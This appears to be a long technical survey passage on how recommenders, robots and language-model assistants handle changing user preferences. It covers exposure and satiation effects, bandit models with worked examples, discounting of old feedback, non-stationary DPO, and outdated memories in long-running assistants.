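A 2017 meta-analysis of 268 curves from 81 articles found that liking typically rises with exposure and then falls. *Headlines win elections* reports that experiments reliably find an increase in liking after about ten presentations, but that the effect reverses for some kinds of material, especially after 30 or more.

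The 2017 meta-analysis found this rise and fall for images but not for sounds. However, Szpunar, Schellenberg and Pliner found it for music when people listened closely, at least for the most realistic pieces. When people heard the music incidentally, their liking rose with repeated hearings and did not later fall. People may therefore keep liking a song for longer when they hear it in a café than when they listen through headphones, and a service that counts each as one play will misjudge the effect of at least one of them.

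Repeated exposure doesn't always increase liking. Delplanque, Coppin and colleagues (2015), in *The mere exposure effect depends on an odor's initial pleasantness*, had people smell the same odours in several sessions. Ratings rose for neutral and mildly pleasant odours but not for unpleasant or very pleasant ones. A study of faces, described in *The Psychologist*, the magazine of the British Psychological Society, found substantial evidence against any effect of exposure, even though it followed methods that had produced the effect before.

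How much people like something may depend more on how often they see it relative to the alternatives than on how often they see it in total. Mrkva and Van Boven (2020), in *Salience Theory of Mere Exposure*, compared earlier experiments in which people saw certain Chinese characters nine times. On a scale from −3 to 3, they rated these characters 0.77 when the others appeared three times, 0.20 when some appeared 81 times, and −0.02 when some appeared 243 times. The experiments may have differed in other ways, so Mrkva and Van Boven ran their own, varying relative and absolute exposure separately. Appearing more often than the alternatives increased liking, while the absolute number of appearances had no significant effect.

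This makes it hard to see the extra liking as discovery. If people were finding out how much they already liked a character, it shouldn't matter how often they saw a different one. When a recommender supplies the exposure, the extra liking is influence, which is covered in a later section. Promoting one song could also make listeners like its neighbours less.

Growth in liking and satiation can follow each other in the same person. Kapoor describes an analysis of listening histories from the music service Last.fm. Right after listeners had played something, they were more likely than average to choose it again. Once they had played it enough times, they became less likely than average to choose it. After enough time away they came back to it, though there were some items they never returned to. The histories record what people chose, not how much they enjoyed it, so we can't tell from them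 whether someone tired of a song or, say, finished an album.

### What the payoff depends on

Bandit models of satiation differ mainly in what they track. In a rotting bandit, an arm's average payoff depends on how many times the learner has pulled it, and never goes up. *Rotting Bandits* (Levine, Crammer and Mannor, 2017) was motivated by advertisements that become less effective each time a person sees them. If the learner knows the average payoffs, its best policy is greedy, which means always pulling the arm with the highest current average payoff. Because pulling an arm never raises its later payoffs, the learner has no reason to accept a lower payoff now to reach a higher one later.

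Greedy choice works only because the rewards it passes over remain available later. *A single algorithm for both restless and rested rotting bandits* proves that it can fail if one arm loses value with each pull and another loses value with time. Suppose a song gives a reward of 0.6 on its first play and 0.4 on its second, while a news bulletin gives 0.5 today and nothing tomorrow. A greedy learner plays the song both days and gets 1.0, but playing the bulletin today and the song tomorrow would give 1.1. The proof covers learners that already know every reward, so more data wouldn't help.

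A rotting arm never recovers, so the model suits a joke better than a song, which people can enjoy again after a break. *Recharging Bandits* (Immorlica) presents a model in which an arm's payoff instead rises with the time since the learner last pulled it. The curve is concave, so the first day of rest restores at least as much as the tenth. Recharging makes planning much harder. *Non-Stationary Bandits under Recharging Payoffs* (Papadigenopoulos, Caramanis and Shakkottai, 2022) notes that finding the best schedule is NP-hard even when the learner knows every payoff curve.

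*Blocking Bandits* (Basu, Sen and colleagues, 2019) simplifies recovery by making it all-or-nothing. After the learner plays an arm, it can't play that arm again for a fixed number of rounds, and then the arm gives its full reward again. Timing still matters. Suppose two songs each give a reward of 1 and need three rounds of rest, a third gives 0.9 and needs one round, and silence gives 0. A greedy learner plays the two best songs, then the third, and then has only silence left, so it gets a total reward of 2.9 every four rounds. It could get 3.8 by playing the third song after each of the better ones.

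Basu and colleagues proved that greedy choice still collects at least 1 − 1/e, or about 63%, of the best possible total reward in the long run. Blocking also makes it easier to learn the arms' rewards, because the best arm is often unavailable and the learner can then try the others without losing any extra reward.

| Model | What the payoff depends on | Effect of rest | Greedy choice when payoffs are known |
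|---|---|---|---|
| Rotting | Number of plays so far | None | Best possible |
| Recharging | Time since the last play | Gradual recovery | Can lose, and the best schedule is NP-hard to find |
| Blocking | Whether the fixed rest is over | Full recovery at once | At least 63% of the best in the long run |
| Rebounding | A level that builds up and fades | Gradual recovery | Best for identical arms, but can lose otherwise |

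Recharging and blocking bandits treat a song the listener heard once an hour ago the same as one they heard ten times in a row, ending an hour ago, because the same time has passed since each was last played. The rebounding bandit was designed to distinguish the two cases.

### A satiation level that builds up and fades

Leqi, Kılınç-Karzan and colleagues (2021), in *Rebounding Bandits for Modeling Satiation Effects*, give each arm a satiation level that starts at zero. After the first play, it changes every round:

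satiation now = γ × (satiation last round + 1 if the learner played the arm last round) + noise

payoff = b − λ × satiation now

The base reward b is the arm's reward when the person is not at all tired of the item. The retention γ, between 0 and 1, is the share of satiation that remains from one round to the next. The influence λ sets how much satiation lowers the reward. The noise represents everything else that affects how tired the person is of the item. The learner can work out the satiation level only when it plays the arm, because that is when it observes a reward.

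Suppose a song has b = 3, γ = 0.5 and λ = 3, with no noise. The first play gives a reward of 3. Satiation then rises to 0.5, so the second play gives 1.5. Satiation next rises to 0.75 and then 0.875, so the third play gives 0.75 and the fourth 0.375. The reward falls by less each time and approaches 0 without going below it. With λ = 4 it would approach −1, which makes sense if the listener would rather have silence.

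If the service rests the song for one round after those four plays, the next play yields a reward of about 1.59. The reward is 2.30 after two rounds of rest and 2.65 after three. If the listener had heard the song only once before a one-round rest, the reward would be 2.25 instead of 1.59. Under the recharging model, the reward would have to be the same in both cases.

The retention factor γ, the fraction of satiation that remains from one day to the next, can represent satiation that fades quickly, as with macaroni, or slowly, as with a favourite song. If γ is 0.5, less than 1% of the satiation remains after a week. If 80% remained after three weeks, γ would be about 0.99.

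### Why rotating works for similar items

When all the arms have the same b, γ and λ, the best plan is to play them in rotation. Without noise, the total reward over T rounds is

total reward = b × T − λ × sum of γ^gap over every pair of plays of the same arm

where the gap is the number of rounds from one play to the other. The first term is fixed, so the learner can only try to make the sum small. Every pair of plays of the same song costs something, and a close pair costs the most.

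With two such songs, A and B, and four rounds, AABB earns 9, ABBA earns 10.125 and ABAB earns 10.5. In ABBA, the gap between plays of the same song is 3 for A and 1 for B, while in ABAB it is 2 for both. Lengthening a gap from 1 to 2 adds 0.75 to the reward, but lengthening it from 2 to 3 adds only 0.375, so ABBA's long gap doesn't make up for its short one. Rotating through K arms gives every arm a gap of exactly K.

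A greedy learner arrives at the same rotation without planning or knowing γ or λ. After it plays A, the other arms are fresher, so it plays one of those, and by the time it has played them all, A has gone unplayed the longest. Leqi and colleagues note that this matches marketing research, which finds that shoppers keep switching brands even when price and promotion can't explain it. People can't solve a scheduling problem every time they want a song, but when the songs are similar, they can do just as well by picking whichever appeals most.

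### When the greedy choice loses

Greedy choice can fail when one arm has a higher base reward than another. Suppose there are four rounds, both songs have γ = 0.5 and λ = 1, and their base rewards are 1.875 and 1. The greedy learner plays the better song in the first three rounds and earns 1.875, 1.375 and 1.125. In round four both songs give a reward of 1, so its total is 5.375 whichever it picks.

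Suppose the learner plays the weaker song in round three. It gets 1 instead of 1.125, a loss of 0.125. But the better song has rested for a round, so it yields 1.5 instead of 1 in round four. The total is 5.75, a net gain of 0.375. The greedy learner doesn't get this gain because it chooses each song by its immediate reward, ignoring how playing it reduces later rewards.

To avoid the problem, the learner can plan several rounds at a time. Leqi and colleagues call this w-lookahead, where w is the number of rounds in each plan. When w is 1, the learner chooses greedily. They tested it on five arms with known parameters. Finding the best plan for a full 30 rounds took 1,610 seconds. Planning up to 15 rounds at a time took less than two seconds and earned a similar total. For 100 rounds, the software couldn't prove it had the best plan after 24 hours, while the shorter plans took less than 40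 seconds.

### Explore-Estimate-Plan

A real service doesn't know how fast its listeners tire of each song. Leqi and colleagues' algorithm for this case, Explore-Estimate-Plan, works in three stages:

1. Play each arm many times in a row. With K arms and T rounds in total, each arm gets about T^(2/3)/K plays.
2. Estimate each arm's b, γ and λ from the payoffs.
3. Use w-lookahead with these estimates for the remaining rounds.

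The estimation is simpler than it sounds. The first play shows b, because the person has no satiation yet. The learner then records how far each later payoff falls below b. During consecutive plays, these shortfalls follow a straight line:

next shortfall = γ × current shortfall + λγ + noise

The learner fits the line by least squares. The slope estimates γ, and the intercept divided by the slope estimates λ. In the earlier example, the payoffs of 3, 1.5, 0.75 and 0.375 give shortfalls of 0, 1.5, 2.25 and 2.625. The line through the pairs of successive shortfalls has a slope of 0.5 and an intercept of 1.5, so λ is 1.5/0.5 = 3, which matches the example. With noise, the errors in both estimates shrink in inverse proportion to the square root of the number of plays.

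For a long enough game, the algorithm's regret grows no faster than

√K × T^(2/3) × log T

Ignoring the logarithm, going from 1,000 rounds to a million multiplies this bound by 100, so the bound on regret per round falls to a tenth of its earlier value. But the guarantee uses a lenient measure of regret, which divides the game into blocks of w rounds and compares the learner, in each block, with the best fixed sequence of plays from that point on. If the learner has made someone sick of their favourite song by the end of one block, the comparison in the next block starts with the listener already in that state. Policy regret, the benchmark Genalti and colleagues use, would include that damage.

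A real listener would also find the first stage unbearable. With five songs, the algorithm plays each one about 20 times in a row if there are 1,000 rounds, and about 2,000 times if there are a million. The model doesn't account for the possibility that the listener will leave.

Leqi and colleagues show that the learner can instead explore in rotation, or at any other fixed interval, and keep a guarantee of the same order. This is more pleasant for the listener but gives less information about satiation. In a rotation of five songs, the slope of the line is γ⁵ instead of γ. If γ is 0.5, the slope is about 0.03, and an error in measuring it can grow up to 16-fold in the estimate of γ.

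In simulations with five arms and games of 60 to 400 rounds, regret grew at close to the predicted rate. But the simulated people's satiation followed the model's assumptions exactly. Each arm's satiation was independent of the others, so a listener tired of one piano ballad would be no less keen to hear another. Leqi and colleagues suggest allowing for such links in future work, and give the example of a diner who is sick of one pizzeria and so avoids another. Enjoyment also never grows with exposure in their model, so the first play is the best one apart from noise, which is wrong for any song that takes a few listens to like.

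### What a stationary learner does with a favourite

A learner that assumes fixed tastes will first play a favourite too often and then stop playing it. Suppose it can choose between the song with b = 3, γ = 0.5 and λ = 3 and a news bulletin that always gives a reward of 1. It tries the bulletin once and the song once, then keeps choosing whichever has the higher average reward.

The song's average reward stays above 1 for five plays, even though the fifth yields less than 0.2. After the sixth, the average falls to 0.98, and the learner switches permanently to the bulletin, which yields 1 a round. Playing the song every third round and the bulletin in between would have yielded about 1.52 a round in the long run.

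Occasional exploration doesn't fix this. If the learner tries the song again after a long rest, it gets almost 3 and the average rises well above 1. The learner then plays the song five more times in a row, until the average is back at 0.98. It can repeat this cycle for years, because the average doesn't distinguish plays when the listener was rested from plays when they weren't.

Levine and colleagues simulated a favourite option that becomes permanently worse. In a game of 30,000 rounds, one arm always gave an average reward of 0.5, while the other gave 1 for its first 7,500 pulls and 0.4 after that. The second arm's overall average would take another 37,500 pulls to fall to 0.5, but at most 22,500 rounds remained. The stationary algorithm they tested, UCB1, doesn't rely on averages alone, because it adds a bonus for arms it has tried less. In all 100 runs, it still did worse than each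 of the three algorithms that gave less weight to old rewards.

Forgetting old rewards helped less when payoffs declined gradually. An algorithm that discounted old rewards beat UCB1 in 55 of 100 runs in one set-up and 40 in another. One that used only a recent window of rewards beat it in 15 and 50 runs, respectively. If the favourite song can recover, forgetting helps the learner stop overplaying it sooner. But the learner's estimate then rests mainly on the latest plays, which were the worst, so it is even less likely to return to the song.

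### Satiation in deployed recommenders

These losses come from simulations and worked examples. *Decomposing Staleness in Recommender Systems* (2026) reports a live-feed test of a different problem, in which items go stale because something newer has superseded them or because they have aged. Two filters remove such items, and the researchers switched both off for one group of users for two months. Compared with that group, users with the filters dismissed items 0.16% less often, engaged positively 0.26% more, and had feeds that were 0.13% more diverse. These effects are small but larger than the statistical uncertainty.

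An old news story goes stale even for people who never saw it, so this change is restless, whereas satiation depends on what each person has seen. *Decomposing Staleness in Recommender Systems* therefore doesn't measure how much a feed would gain by tracking each user's satiation, but it suggests that the gain might be hard to measure. Users complained about stale items too rarely for complaints to determine the result of any single test, so the researchers had to sample items and rate their staleness each week.

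People can tire of novelty as well as repetition, so showing them something new is a limited remedy for satiation. *Modeling User Exploration Saturation* (2026) argues that each user has a limit beyond which more unfamiliar items stop helping, and that users with short histories tend to reach it earlier. If this is right, a service that answers every sign of boredom with unfamiliar music will do worst with its newest listeners. It can instead rest a song by playing an old favourite the listener hasn't heard for a while.

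## Tracking drift by giving old feedback less weight

If a listener is tired of a song, the service can rest it and the enjoyment comes back. A taste that has drifted may never come back. Drift is restless change, which continues whatever the system offers, so old preference reports gradually become misleading. Researchers have three standard remedies, and all of them make the learner rely less on old reports:

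- A sliding window uses only the latest reports, such as the last 40, and ignores the rest.
- Discounting old feedback keeps every report but gives it less weight the older it is. With a discount of γ, a report followed by k newer ones has a weight of γ^k.
- Change detection weighs all reports equally until the recent ones look different from the earlier ones. The learner then throws the earlier ones away and restarts.

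A learner with a short memory averages few reports, so its estimates are noisy. A longer memory makes the estimates steadier, but they may describe a taste the person no longer has. The same problem comes up when software learns how a machine responds to its controls. *Model-Based Reinforcement Learning for Control under Time-Varying Dynamics* (2026) shows that a longer memory gives the learner more data but also more bias. In a test on a simulated pendulum whose controls became weaker partway through, learners that restarted or kept only a window of recent data adapted, while one that kept all its data went on losing reward at a steady rate.

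### How much to remember

With a discount of 0.95, the weights are 1, 0.95, 0.9025 and so on. They add up to 1/(1 − 0.95) = 20, so the learner in effect averages over about 20 reports. A report loses half its weight once about 14 newer ones have arrived.

Suppose a listener repeatedly chooses between jazz and blues, and picks their current favourite 73% of the time. The service calculates the share of choices that went to jazz, giving older choices less weight, and plays jazz if that share is above half. If the listener's favourite flips every 200 choices, the service is wrong for about 14 choices after each flip, while choices from before the flip still have most of the weight. It is then nearly always right until the next flip, so it plays the favourite about 93% of the time.

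If the favourite flips every 10 reports, the same discount leaves the service right only about half the time, which is no better than chance. Even just before a flip, the 10 reports that reflect the current taste have only 40% of the weight, and the older ones partly cancel them out. The estimated chance that the listener picks their favourite is then 56% instead of 73%. Random variation moves the estimate by about 7 percentage points, which is enough to hide a 6-point lead over 50%.

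With a discount of 0.7, the estimate draws on only about three reports' worth of feedback. It reflects a flip in the listener's taste after two new reports, but it is so noisy that the system picks the wrong genre about one time in eight even when the listener's taste hasn't changed for months.

| Discount | Weights add up to | Right if taste flips every 10 reports | Right if taste flips every 200 reports |
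|---|---|---|---|
| 0.7 | 3.3 | About 66% | About 86% |
| 0.95 | 20 | About 50% | About 93% |
| None | Every report so far | About 50% | About 50% |

Without a discount on old reports, the service mostly sticks with the listener's first favourite. After the first 200 reports, it takes another 200 to outweigh them, and by then the listener's taste has flipped back.

A sliding window of 39 reports is as noisy as a discount of 0.95, but after a preference flips, it takes 20 new reports to switch sides, compared with 14 for the discounted learner. But after 39 new reports, the window contains no outdated ones, while the discounted learner still gives them 14% of the weight.

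Change detection lets the learner have a long memory in quiet periods, but the designer has to choose how sensitive it is. Suppose the service checks every 10 reports and restarts if a listener who used to pick jazz 73% of the time picked it at most three times in those 10. This rule gives a false alarm about once in 180 checks. If the listener's favourite has flipped, the first 10 new reports trigger a restart 73% of the time. But if their share of jazz choices falls only to 60%, each check has about a 5% chance of triggering a restart, so a slowly drifting taste can change a lot before the service responds.

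### Regret against a moving target

Dynamic regret compares the learner with whichever arm is best in each round, instead of with the single best arm as the usual measure does. Researchers often study this in the dueling bandit, where the learner offers two arms each round and sees only which one the person prefers. If P_t(x, y) is the probability that the person prefers x to y in round t, and the learner offers arms a and b, then

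dynamic regret = sum over rounds of ½ × [P_t(best arm, a) + P_t(best arm, b) − 1]

The regret for a round is zero when the learner offers the best arm against itself, because the person is equally likely to pick either copy. If the best arm would beat each of the offered arms 73% of the time, the regret for that round is 0.73 − 0.5 = 0.23.

*ANACONDA* (2022) gives an example of how badly the usual measure, regret against a fixed arm, can mislead. The first of two arms always wins in the first half of the game, and the second always wins in the second half. Suppose the learner offers the first arm against itself in all 1,000 rounds. It has no regret compared with always offering the first arm, and none compared with always offering the second, because its early gains cancel its later losses. But its dynamic regret is 250, or half a point for each of the last 500 rounds.

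How low dynamic regret can be depends on how much the person's tastes change. Saha and Gupta (2021), in *Optimal and Efficient Dynamic Regret Algorithms for Non-Stationary Dueling Bandits*, use two measures:

number of switches S = number of rounds in which any preference probability changes

total variation V = sum over rounds of the largest change in any preference probability

If a listener's chance of choosing jazz over blues drops from 73% to 27% in one round, that is one switch and a total variation of 0.46. If the chance drops by one percentage point a round instead, there are 46 switches, but the total variation is still 0.46. The number of switches is therefore a good measure for tastes that change suddenly and rarely, and total variation is better for tastes that change gradually.

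### What a learner can track from comparisons

Saha and Gupta's algorithm runs two copies of a standard bandit algorithm, and each copy picks one of the two arms to offer. The copy whose arm wins gets a reward of 1, and the other gets 0. Each copy then adjusts its arms' weights according to how well they did. In the version for changing tastes, each copy also gives every arm a small equal share of the total weight after each round. An arm that has been losing for a long time therefore keeps enough weight to recover quickly if the person starts to like it.

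With K arms and T rounds, and ignoring constants and logarithms, the algorithm's dynamic regret is at most

√(S × K × T), if the learner knows the number of switches

(V × K)^(1/3) × T^(2/3), if it knows the total variation

Saha and Gupta also proved that no algorithm can improve on either rate in the worst case. If their algorithm isn't given the number of switches, S, its upper limit on regret is √S times as large, or ten times as large for 100 switches.

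These limits are reassuring only when change is rare. If a person's favourite flips every 200 rounds forever, S grows in proportion to T, and so does √(S × K × T). The limit on average regret per round then stays the same however long the learner runs. Regret keeps accumulating because the learner has to detect each flip from new reports and makes mistakes until it does.

Some changes don't matter much, though, such as changes in how a listener ranks other genres when jazz is always their favorite. Suk and Agarwal (2023), in *When Can We Track Significant Preference Shifts in Dueling Bandits?*, count only significant shifts. A significant shift has happened once every arm has had a total regret of at least √(K × length of the stretch) over some stretch of rounds since the last significant shift. Until then, at least one arm has stayed below that threshold over every stretch, so the learner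 could safely have stuck with it.

Suk and Agarwal give an algorithm whose regret is about √(K × T × significant shifts), without being told how many there will be. It needs the arms to have a ranking in every round, and the preferences to obey two rules. If jazz ranks above blues and blues above metal, then

- jazz must beat metal by at least as much as it beats blues, and by at least as much as blues beats metal.
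- jazz can't beat metal by more than those two margins added together.

Preferences that follow the Bradley-Terry formula obey both rules. Without these rules, tracking can be impossible even if there are no significant shifts. In Suk and Agarwal's counterexample, a person has three options and two moods. In one mood, they always choose option 1 over option 3, and slightly prefer 1 to 2 and 2 to 3. In the other mood, all three preferences are reversed. A fair coin flip determines their mood in each round.

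Option 2 is safe because it is never far behind the best. But the moods cancel out, so every comparison comes out 50–50 and the learner can't tell which option is safe. Always offering option 2 would fail in another version of the problem, where option 1 is the safe one and the reports look exactly the same. Suk and Agarwal proved that every algorithm has a regret of at least T/8 in some version of this problem. This is consistent with Saha and Gupta's limit, which also grows in proportion to T when preferences change in about half the rounds.

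### Users who change groups

A recommender can learn about one user from others with similar taste, but then one person's drift can spoil other people's recommendations. Suppose a jazz fan moves on to metal while the recommender still groups them with jazz fans. Metal will then appear popular in the group, so the recommender will suggest it to people who only want jazz.

Huleihel, Pal and Shayevitz (2021), in *Learning User Preferences in Non-Stationary Environments*, model users who belong to a limited number of types and sometimes switch from one type to another. The system can recommend an item to each user only once, as with a film or book, so it can't recheck someone's opinion of the same item. It has to know in advance roughly how often users switch. Their algorithm divides time into batches and starts afresh in each one:

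1. It recommends the same random items to everyone, and groups users who agree on enough of them.
2. It mostly recommends items that did well with similar users, and occasionally tries random ones.
3. From time to time, it repeats the grouping test with new items. It stops making these tailored recommendations to anyone who has moved to a different group until the next batch.

This combines detection with scheduled restarts. Users whose tastes changed have to wait for the next batch before they get good recommendations again, but the restart limits the damage if the test misses a change. Huleihel and colleagues report that on real-world datasets, their algorithm did better than algorithms built for fixed tastes even when tastes didn't change. They take this as a hint that such methods may be worth using in general. However, an advantage in data without drift must come from something other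 than how the algorithm handles drift.

### Robots that discount old answers

*Time-Varying Preference Bandits for Robot Behavior Personalization* (2024) applies discounting to a robot that learns by asking questions. The robot shows a person two ways of moving, and the person picks one. It describes each movement by a few features, such as how high the arm goes and how close it comes to a laptop, and tries to learn how much weight the person gives each feature. The algorithm, called the discounted preference bandit, repeats three steps:

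1. Choose the pair of movements with the highest score, where score = expected difference in reward + α × uncertainty about that difference.
2. Show the pair and record the person's choice.
3. Find the feature weights that best explain all the choices so far, counting each choice less the older it is.

In practice, the robot picks several high-scoring pairs at a time so that the person doesn't have to wait between questions. It also gives old answers less weight when it calculates the uncertainty in step 1. If it hasn't asked about the laptop for a while, it becomes less sure that the person still cares about it, and more likely to ask again. Without this discounting, it might never notice that an old answer was out of date.

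The first part of the score favours easy questions, because people can easily choose between movements that differ a lot in value. But the best and worst movements differ most, so the person may have to watch the robot do something it predicts they will dislike.

If the person's feature weights change B times, regret grows no faster than about B × √(d × T), where d is the number of features and T is the number of questions. Average regret is therefore sure to shrink towards zero only if B grows more slowly than √T. Over 10,000 questions, that means far fewer than 100 changes.

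The researchers ran simulations of driving, throwing a ball into a basket and carrying an object past a laptop. The simulated preferences changed in small steps in all three tasks, and abruptly in a separate driving test. The new method adapted faster than methods that assume fixed preferences. But it also learned faster than all but one of the other methods when preferences were fixed, so some of its success may come from how it chooses questions. The comparison doesn't separate this from the effect of discounting.

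Nine men in their 20s and 30s then tried the discounting method on a real robot arm that carried an object past a laptop. Halfway through, the researchers put a fragile object, such as a wine glass, on the table to change the participants' preferences. Participants rated how well the robot's final movement matched their wishes on a scale from 1 to 7. The discounting robot scored higher than one using the strongest rival method from the simulations, and people found its questions easier to answer (p < 0.05 for both). Ten people who used the ball-throwing simulation over a longer series of questions also favored the discounting method (p < 0.001).

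The wine glass may not have changed anybody's taste. Someone who has always disliked broken glass will want a different path once there is a glass to break. If the researchers took the glass away, a robot that had given the earlier answers less weight would have to learn the old path again, while one that checked whether a glass was present could go straight back to it. In *Learning Preferences for Interactive Autonomy*, Bıyık (2022) instead has the robot learn a model of how the reward function changes, which could help when the changes follow a pattern.

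### Discounting in the training of language models

Developers who train language models on comparisons may collect them over months or years. Son and colleagues adapted direct preference optimization (DPO) to handle drift in such data. Ordinary DPO bases an answer's reward on how much more likely the model is to give it than a reference copy of the model is. It adjusts the model to make the recorded choices as probable as possible when the Bradley-Terry formula is applied to these rewards.

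Their version, non-stationary DPO, multiplies each comparison's contribution by a weight that depends on its age:

loss = −sum over comparisons of γ^(T − t − 1) × log P(the recorded choice)

Here t is when the person made the choice, and T is the time whose preferences the model should match. When γ is 1, the method is ordinary DPO. It needs a date for every comparison but takes no more computation than DPO.

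The theory also depends on some stronger assumptions, namely a known limit on how much preferences change in total, enough comparisons from every period, and a reference model that gives a wide enough range of answers. The proof covers only a simplified model whose scores are weighted sums of fixed features. Under these conditions, for a given amount of total change, the upper bound on the shortfall in reward shrinks with the fourth root of the number of comparisons. Halving the bound therefore takes 16 times as much data, compared with 4 times for standard methods when preferences are fixed.

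Son and colleagues first compared discounting with a sliding window on artificial data from 100 time steps. Preferences changed gradually during the middle third and stayed fixed otherwise. Both methods beat ordinary DPO. The window worked best when it covered only the final stable third, and did worse when it was long enough to include conflicting older data. Discounting was less sensitive to its setting, with over 80% accuracy for any γ between 0.5 and 0.97, and it needed fewer training steps.

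They then trained a 7-billion-parameter version of Llama 2, a language model that Meta released in 2023. For one dataset, they spread 10,000 comparisons over 100 time steps and labeled them with two existing reward models, switching from the first to the second partway through. They tested whether the trained model agreed with the second reward model. With γ at 0.95, the newest 20 or so steps have most of the influence, which greatly increases the weight of the new labels when the switch comes late.

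| Step when the new labels start | Share of comparisons with new labels | Their share of the weight at γ = 0.95 |
|---|---|---|
| 51 | 50% | 93% |
| 66 | 35% | 84% |
| 81 | 20% | 65% |

When the switch came late and the two reward models disagreed on most of the comparisons, ordinary DPO mostly learned the old preferences. Non-stationary DPO was up to 20 percentage points more accurate, and its accuracy stayed above 50%, the rate expected from guessing, in every case. The two methods did about equally well when the reward models disagreed on 70% or fewer of the comparisons. Discounting did no harm when there was no switch.

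Another dataset imitated gradual drift by moving from US survey answers to German, Japanese or Brazilian ones. Non-stationary DPO scored above 60%, and the methods without a discount scored around 55%. Writing the date into the prompt didn't help much.

In a third dataset, the labels shifted from rewarding helpfulness to rewarding safety. Non-stationary DPO again did better, by over 10 percentage points when the change was gradual. But for sudden changes, Son and colleagues calculated γ from the step when the change happened, which a real developer wouldn't know. The sudden-change results therefore show how well discounting can work with a well-chosen γ, and the results with a constant γ of 0.95 are a fairer test.

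These experiments created drift by swapping one reward model or country for another, so none of them included people who changed their minds. The trained model also stops learning when training ends, so it will fall behind if preferences keep changing.

### Later methods

*A Survey of Direct Preference Optimization* (March 2025) still listed changing preferences as a subject for future research and warned that a model that keeps adapting may lose things it learned earlier. *Overcoming State Inertia* (2025) uses time-dependent weights in DPO on a much smaller scale, within a single conversation. It gives each turn its own weight to handle conflicts between what the user said at different points.

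The robot's algorithm goes back over its old comparisons at every update, so updates take more computation as comparisons accumulate. *Nonstationary Generalized Linear Bandits with Discounted Online Mirror Descent* (2026) presents a newer bandit method that discounts old feedback using constant computation and memory per round. Over T rounds, its dynamic regret grows no faster than T^(3/4) for a given amount of gradual drift, and T^(2/3) for a given number of sudden switches. Going from 10,000 rounds to a million therefore cuts the upper bound on average regret per round to about a third in the first case and about a fifth in the second.

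A learner can also treat time as part of the situation. In *Enhancing Bandit Algorithms with LLMs for Time-varying User Preferences in Streaming Recommendations* (2026), the reward depends on the user, the item and the time period. If the periods recur, as evenings and Decembers do, the learner could reuse its old estimates instead of relearning them.

Discounting everyone's old feedback equally wastes useful data if only some people have changed. *PEARL* (2026) addresses this with selective forgetting. In one test, 75% of simulated users moved towards the opposite of their old tastes over three rounds of training, then stayed there for seven more. Every method did much worse during the change. By the end, PEARL led a greedy method by 3.6 points because it had explored more while tastes were changing. The researchers chose not to test drift that never stops because they consider it unrealistic,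 arguing that preferences settle after a transition. That may be true when someone switches favourite genres, but it is less obvious for someone whose taste follows fashion.

### What discounting throws away

Discounting works poorly for preferences that hardly change and rarely come up, because it treats an old report as less likely to be true than a new one. Suppose someone tells a cooking robot once that they can't stand coriander, and then gives it 300 other reports about food. With a discount of 0.95 per report, the coriander report has about one five-millionth of the weight of a new one, even though the person dislikes coriander as much as ever and had no reason to repeat themselves.

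How much harm this does depends on the learner. If the robot keeps a separate discounted average for each ingredient, the coriander average stays the same, because all its reports lose influence at the same rate. The robot only becomes less certain, and may serve coriander again to check. But if it fits one set of weights to all its reports, as the discounted preference bandit does, newer reports about other dishes can outweigh the old ones about coriander. The fitting method also pulls weights towards zero when there is little evidence for them, so the robot's estimate gradually moves towards the person not minding coriander. In language model training, the same thing could happen to a subject that labellers covered only in the first few months.

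If a system measures the age of a report by the number of reports that came after it, it loses seasonal preferences sooner for people who use it a lot. Someone who rates five songs a day will have given over 1,800 ratings between one Christmas and the next, so last year's ratings of carols will have almost no weight. Measuring age in days would discount feedback at the same rate for heavy and light users, but a discount slow enough to preserve the carol ratings for a year would be far too slow for a listener whose favourite genre changes every month.

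Discounting old feedback also can't reveal a preference the listener hasn't discovered yet. If they have never tried jazz, the service has to play them some. If it discounts feedback quickly, it may have to do so more than once, because their earlier reaction will soon count for little.

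## Long-running assistants and outdated preferences

A chatbot that works as someone's personal assistant for months can still act in November on a remark from March, after the person's preferences have changed. A learner that discounts old feedback can make the opposite mistake and forget a lasting preference, such as that someone can't stand coriander.

### How an old preference stays in use

A language model by itself carries nothing over from one conversation to the next. The software around it has to put the user's past into the prompt, usually in one of three ways:

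- With long context, the software pastes in the whole history. The old preference and the new one are both there, and the model has to work out which still holds.
- With written memory, the model keeps notes about the user. An old note stays if the model doesn't realise that a later remark affects it.
- With retrieval, the software searches the history and passes on only the parts most similar to the user's question. An old preference often resembles the question more closely than the news that made it outdated.

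Putting a user's full history in the context leaves nothing out, but the model must process much more text. Jiang, Yuan and colleagues (2026), in *PersonaMem-v3*, tested assistants on simulated users' activity across social media, chatbots and calendars. GPT-5.5 processed about 417,000 tokens (words or parts of words) per question with the full history, and about 5,300 with notes.

*STALE* (Chao, Bai and colleagues, 2026) gives an example of how retrieval goes wrong. A user says they enjoy cycling to work every day, and months later mentions that they broke a leg playing basketball. If they then ask for help with this week's commute, a search for remarks similar to the request may find the one about cycling but not the one about the broken leg.

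Chao and colleagues also examined LightMem, a system that combines notes with retrieval. When new information contradicted an old entry, that entry was among LightMem's three closest matches 60.5% of the time, but LightMem selected only 3.3% of those old entries for changes, so both entries usually stayed. When the researchers later asked whether the old fact was still true, the old entry ranked first in 88% of searches and the new one in 5%. The new entry was usually in the top 20, but even when it was, the system answered wrongly more than half the time.

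### Life events that change unstated preferences

*HorizonBench* (Li, Paranjape and colleagues, 2026) tested whether models can work out a new preference before the user states it. In one simulated history, a restaurant owner goes through a breakup in September and likes the assistant to answer with stories. Her restaurant then has a fire, the community helps her rebuild, and she wins a heritage award. In December she is nervous about a radio debate and asks for a confidence boost. By then she prefers step-by-step plans, so the right answer gives her three steps for the debate, while the outdated answer tells her a story.

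Real conversations don't show exactly when a preference changed, so Li and colleagues chose the changes first and generated conversations to fit. Each life event has a 15% chance of changing a connected group of two to five preferences. A language model invents the event and the new preferences together, and a short conversation then mentions the event but not the new preferences. Later conversations are consistent with the new preferences and sometimes reveal them.

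To set these numbers, Li and colleagues followed 160 people for 13 weeks. In surveys about two weeks apart, people described a new experience they were planning and rated six preferences it might affect on a seven-point scale. At the next survey, they rated the same six again. The researchers counted an experience as changing preferences if two to five of the six ratings moved by at least 3 points. Of 470 experiences with complete ratings, 17.5% met this test, and the ratings that moved changed by an average of 3.64 points.

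The share would be 45.7% with a cut-off of 2 points instead of 3, and 6.6% with a cut-off of 4. The estimate also doesn't subtract how much the ratings would have moved without any event, so some of the change may be noise. Nearly all the participants were under 40, and 87% worked in data annotation or AI training.

The survey shows how often and how much preferences change, but the language model chose the new preferences. Li and colleagues checked these choices on 60 questions by showing three people the old preference and the user's remarks about the event. At least two of the three picked the intended new preference from five options on 87% of the questions.

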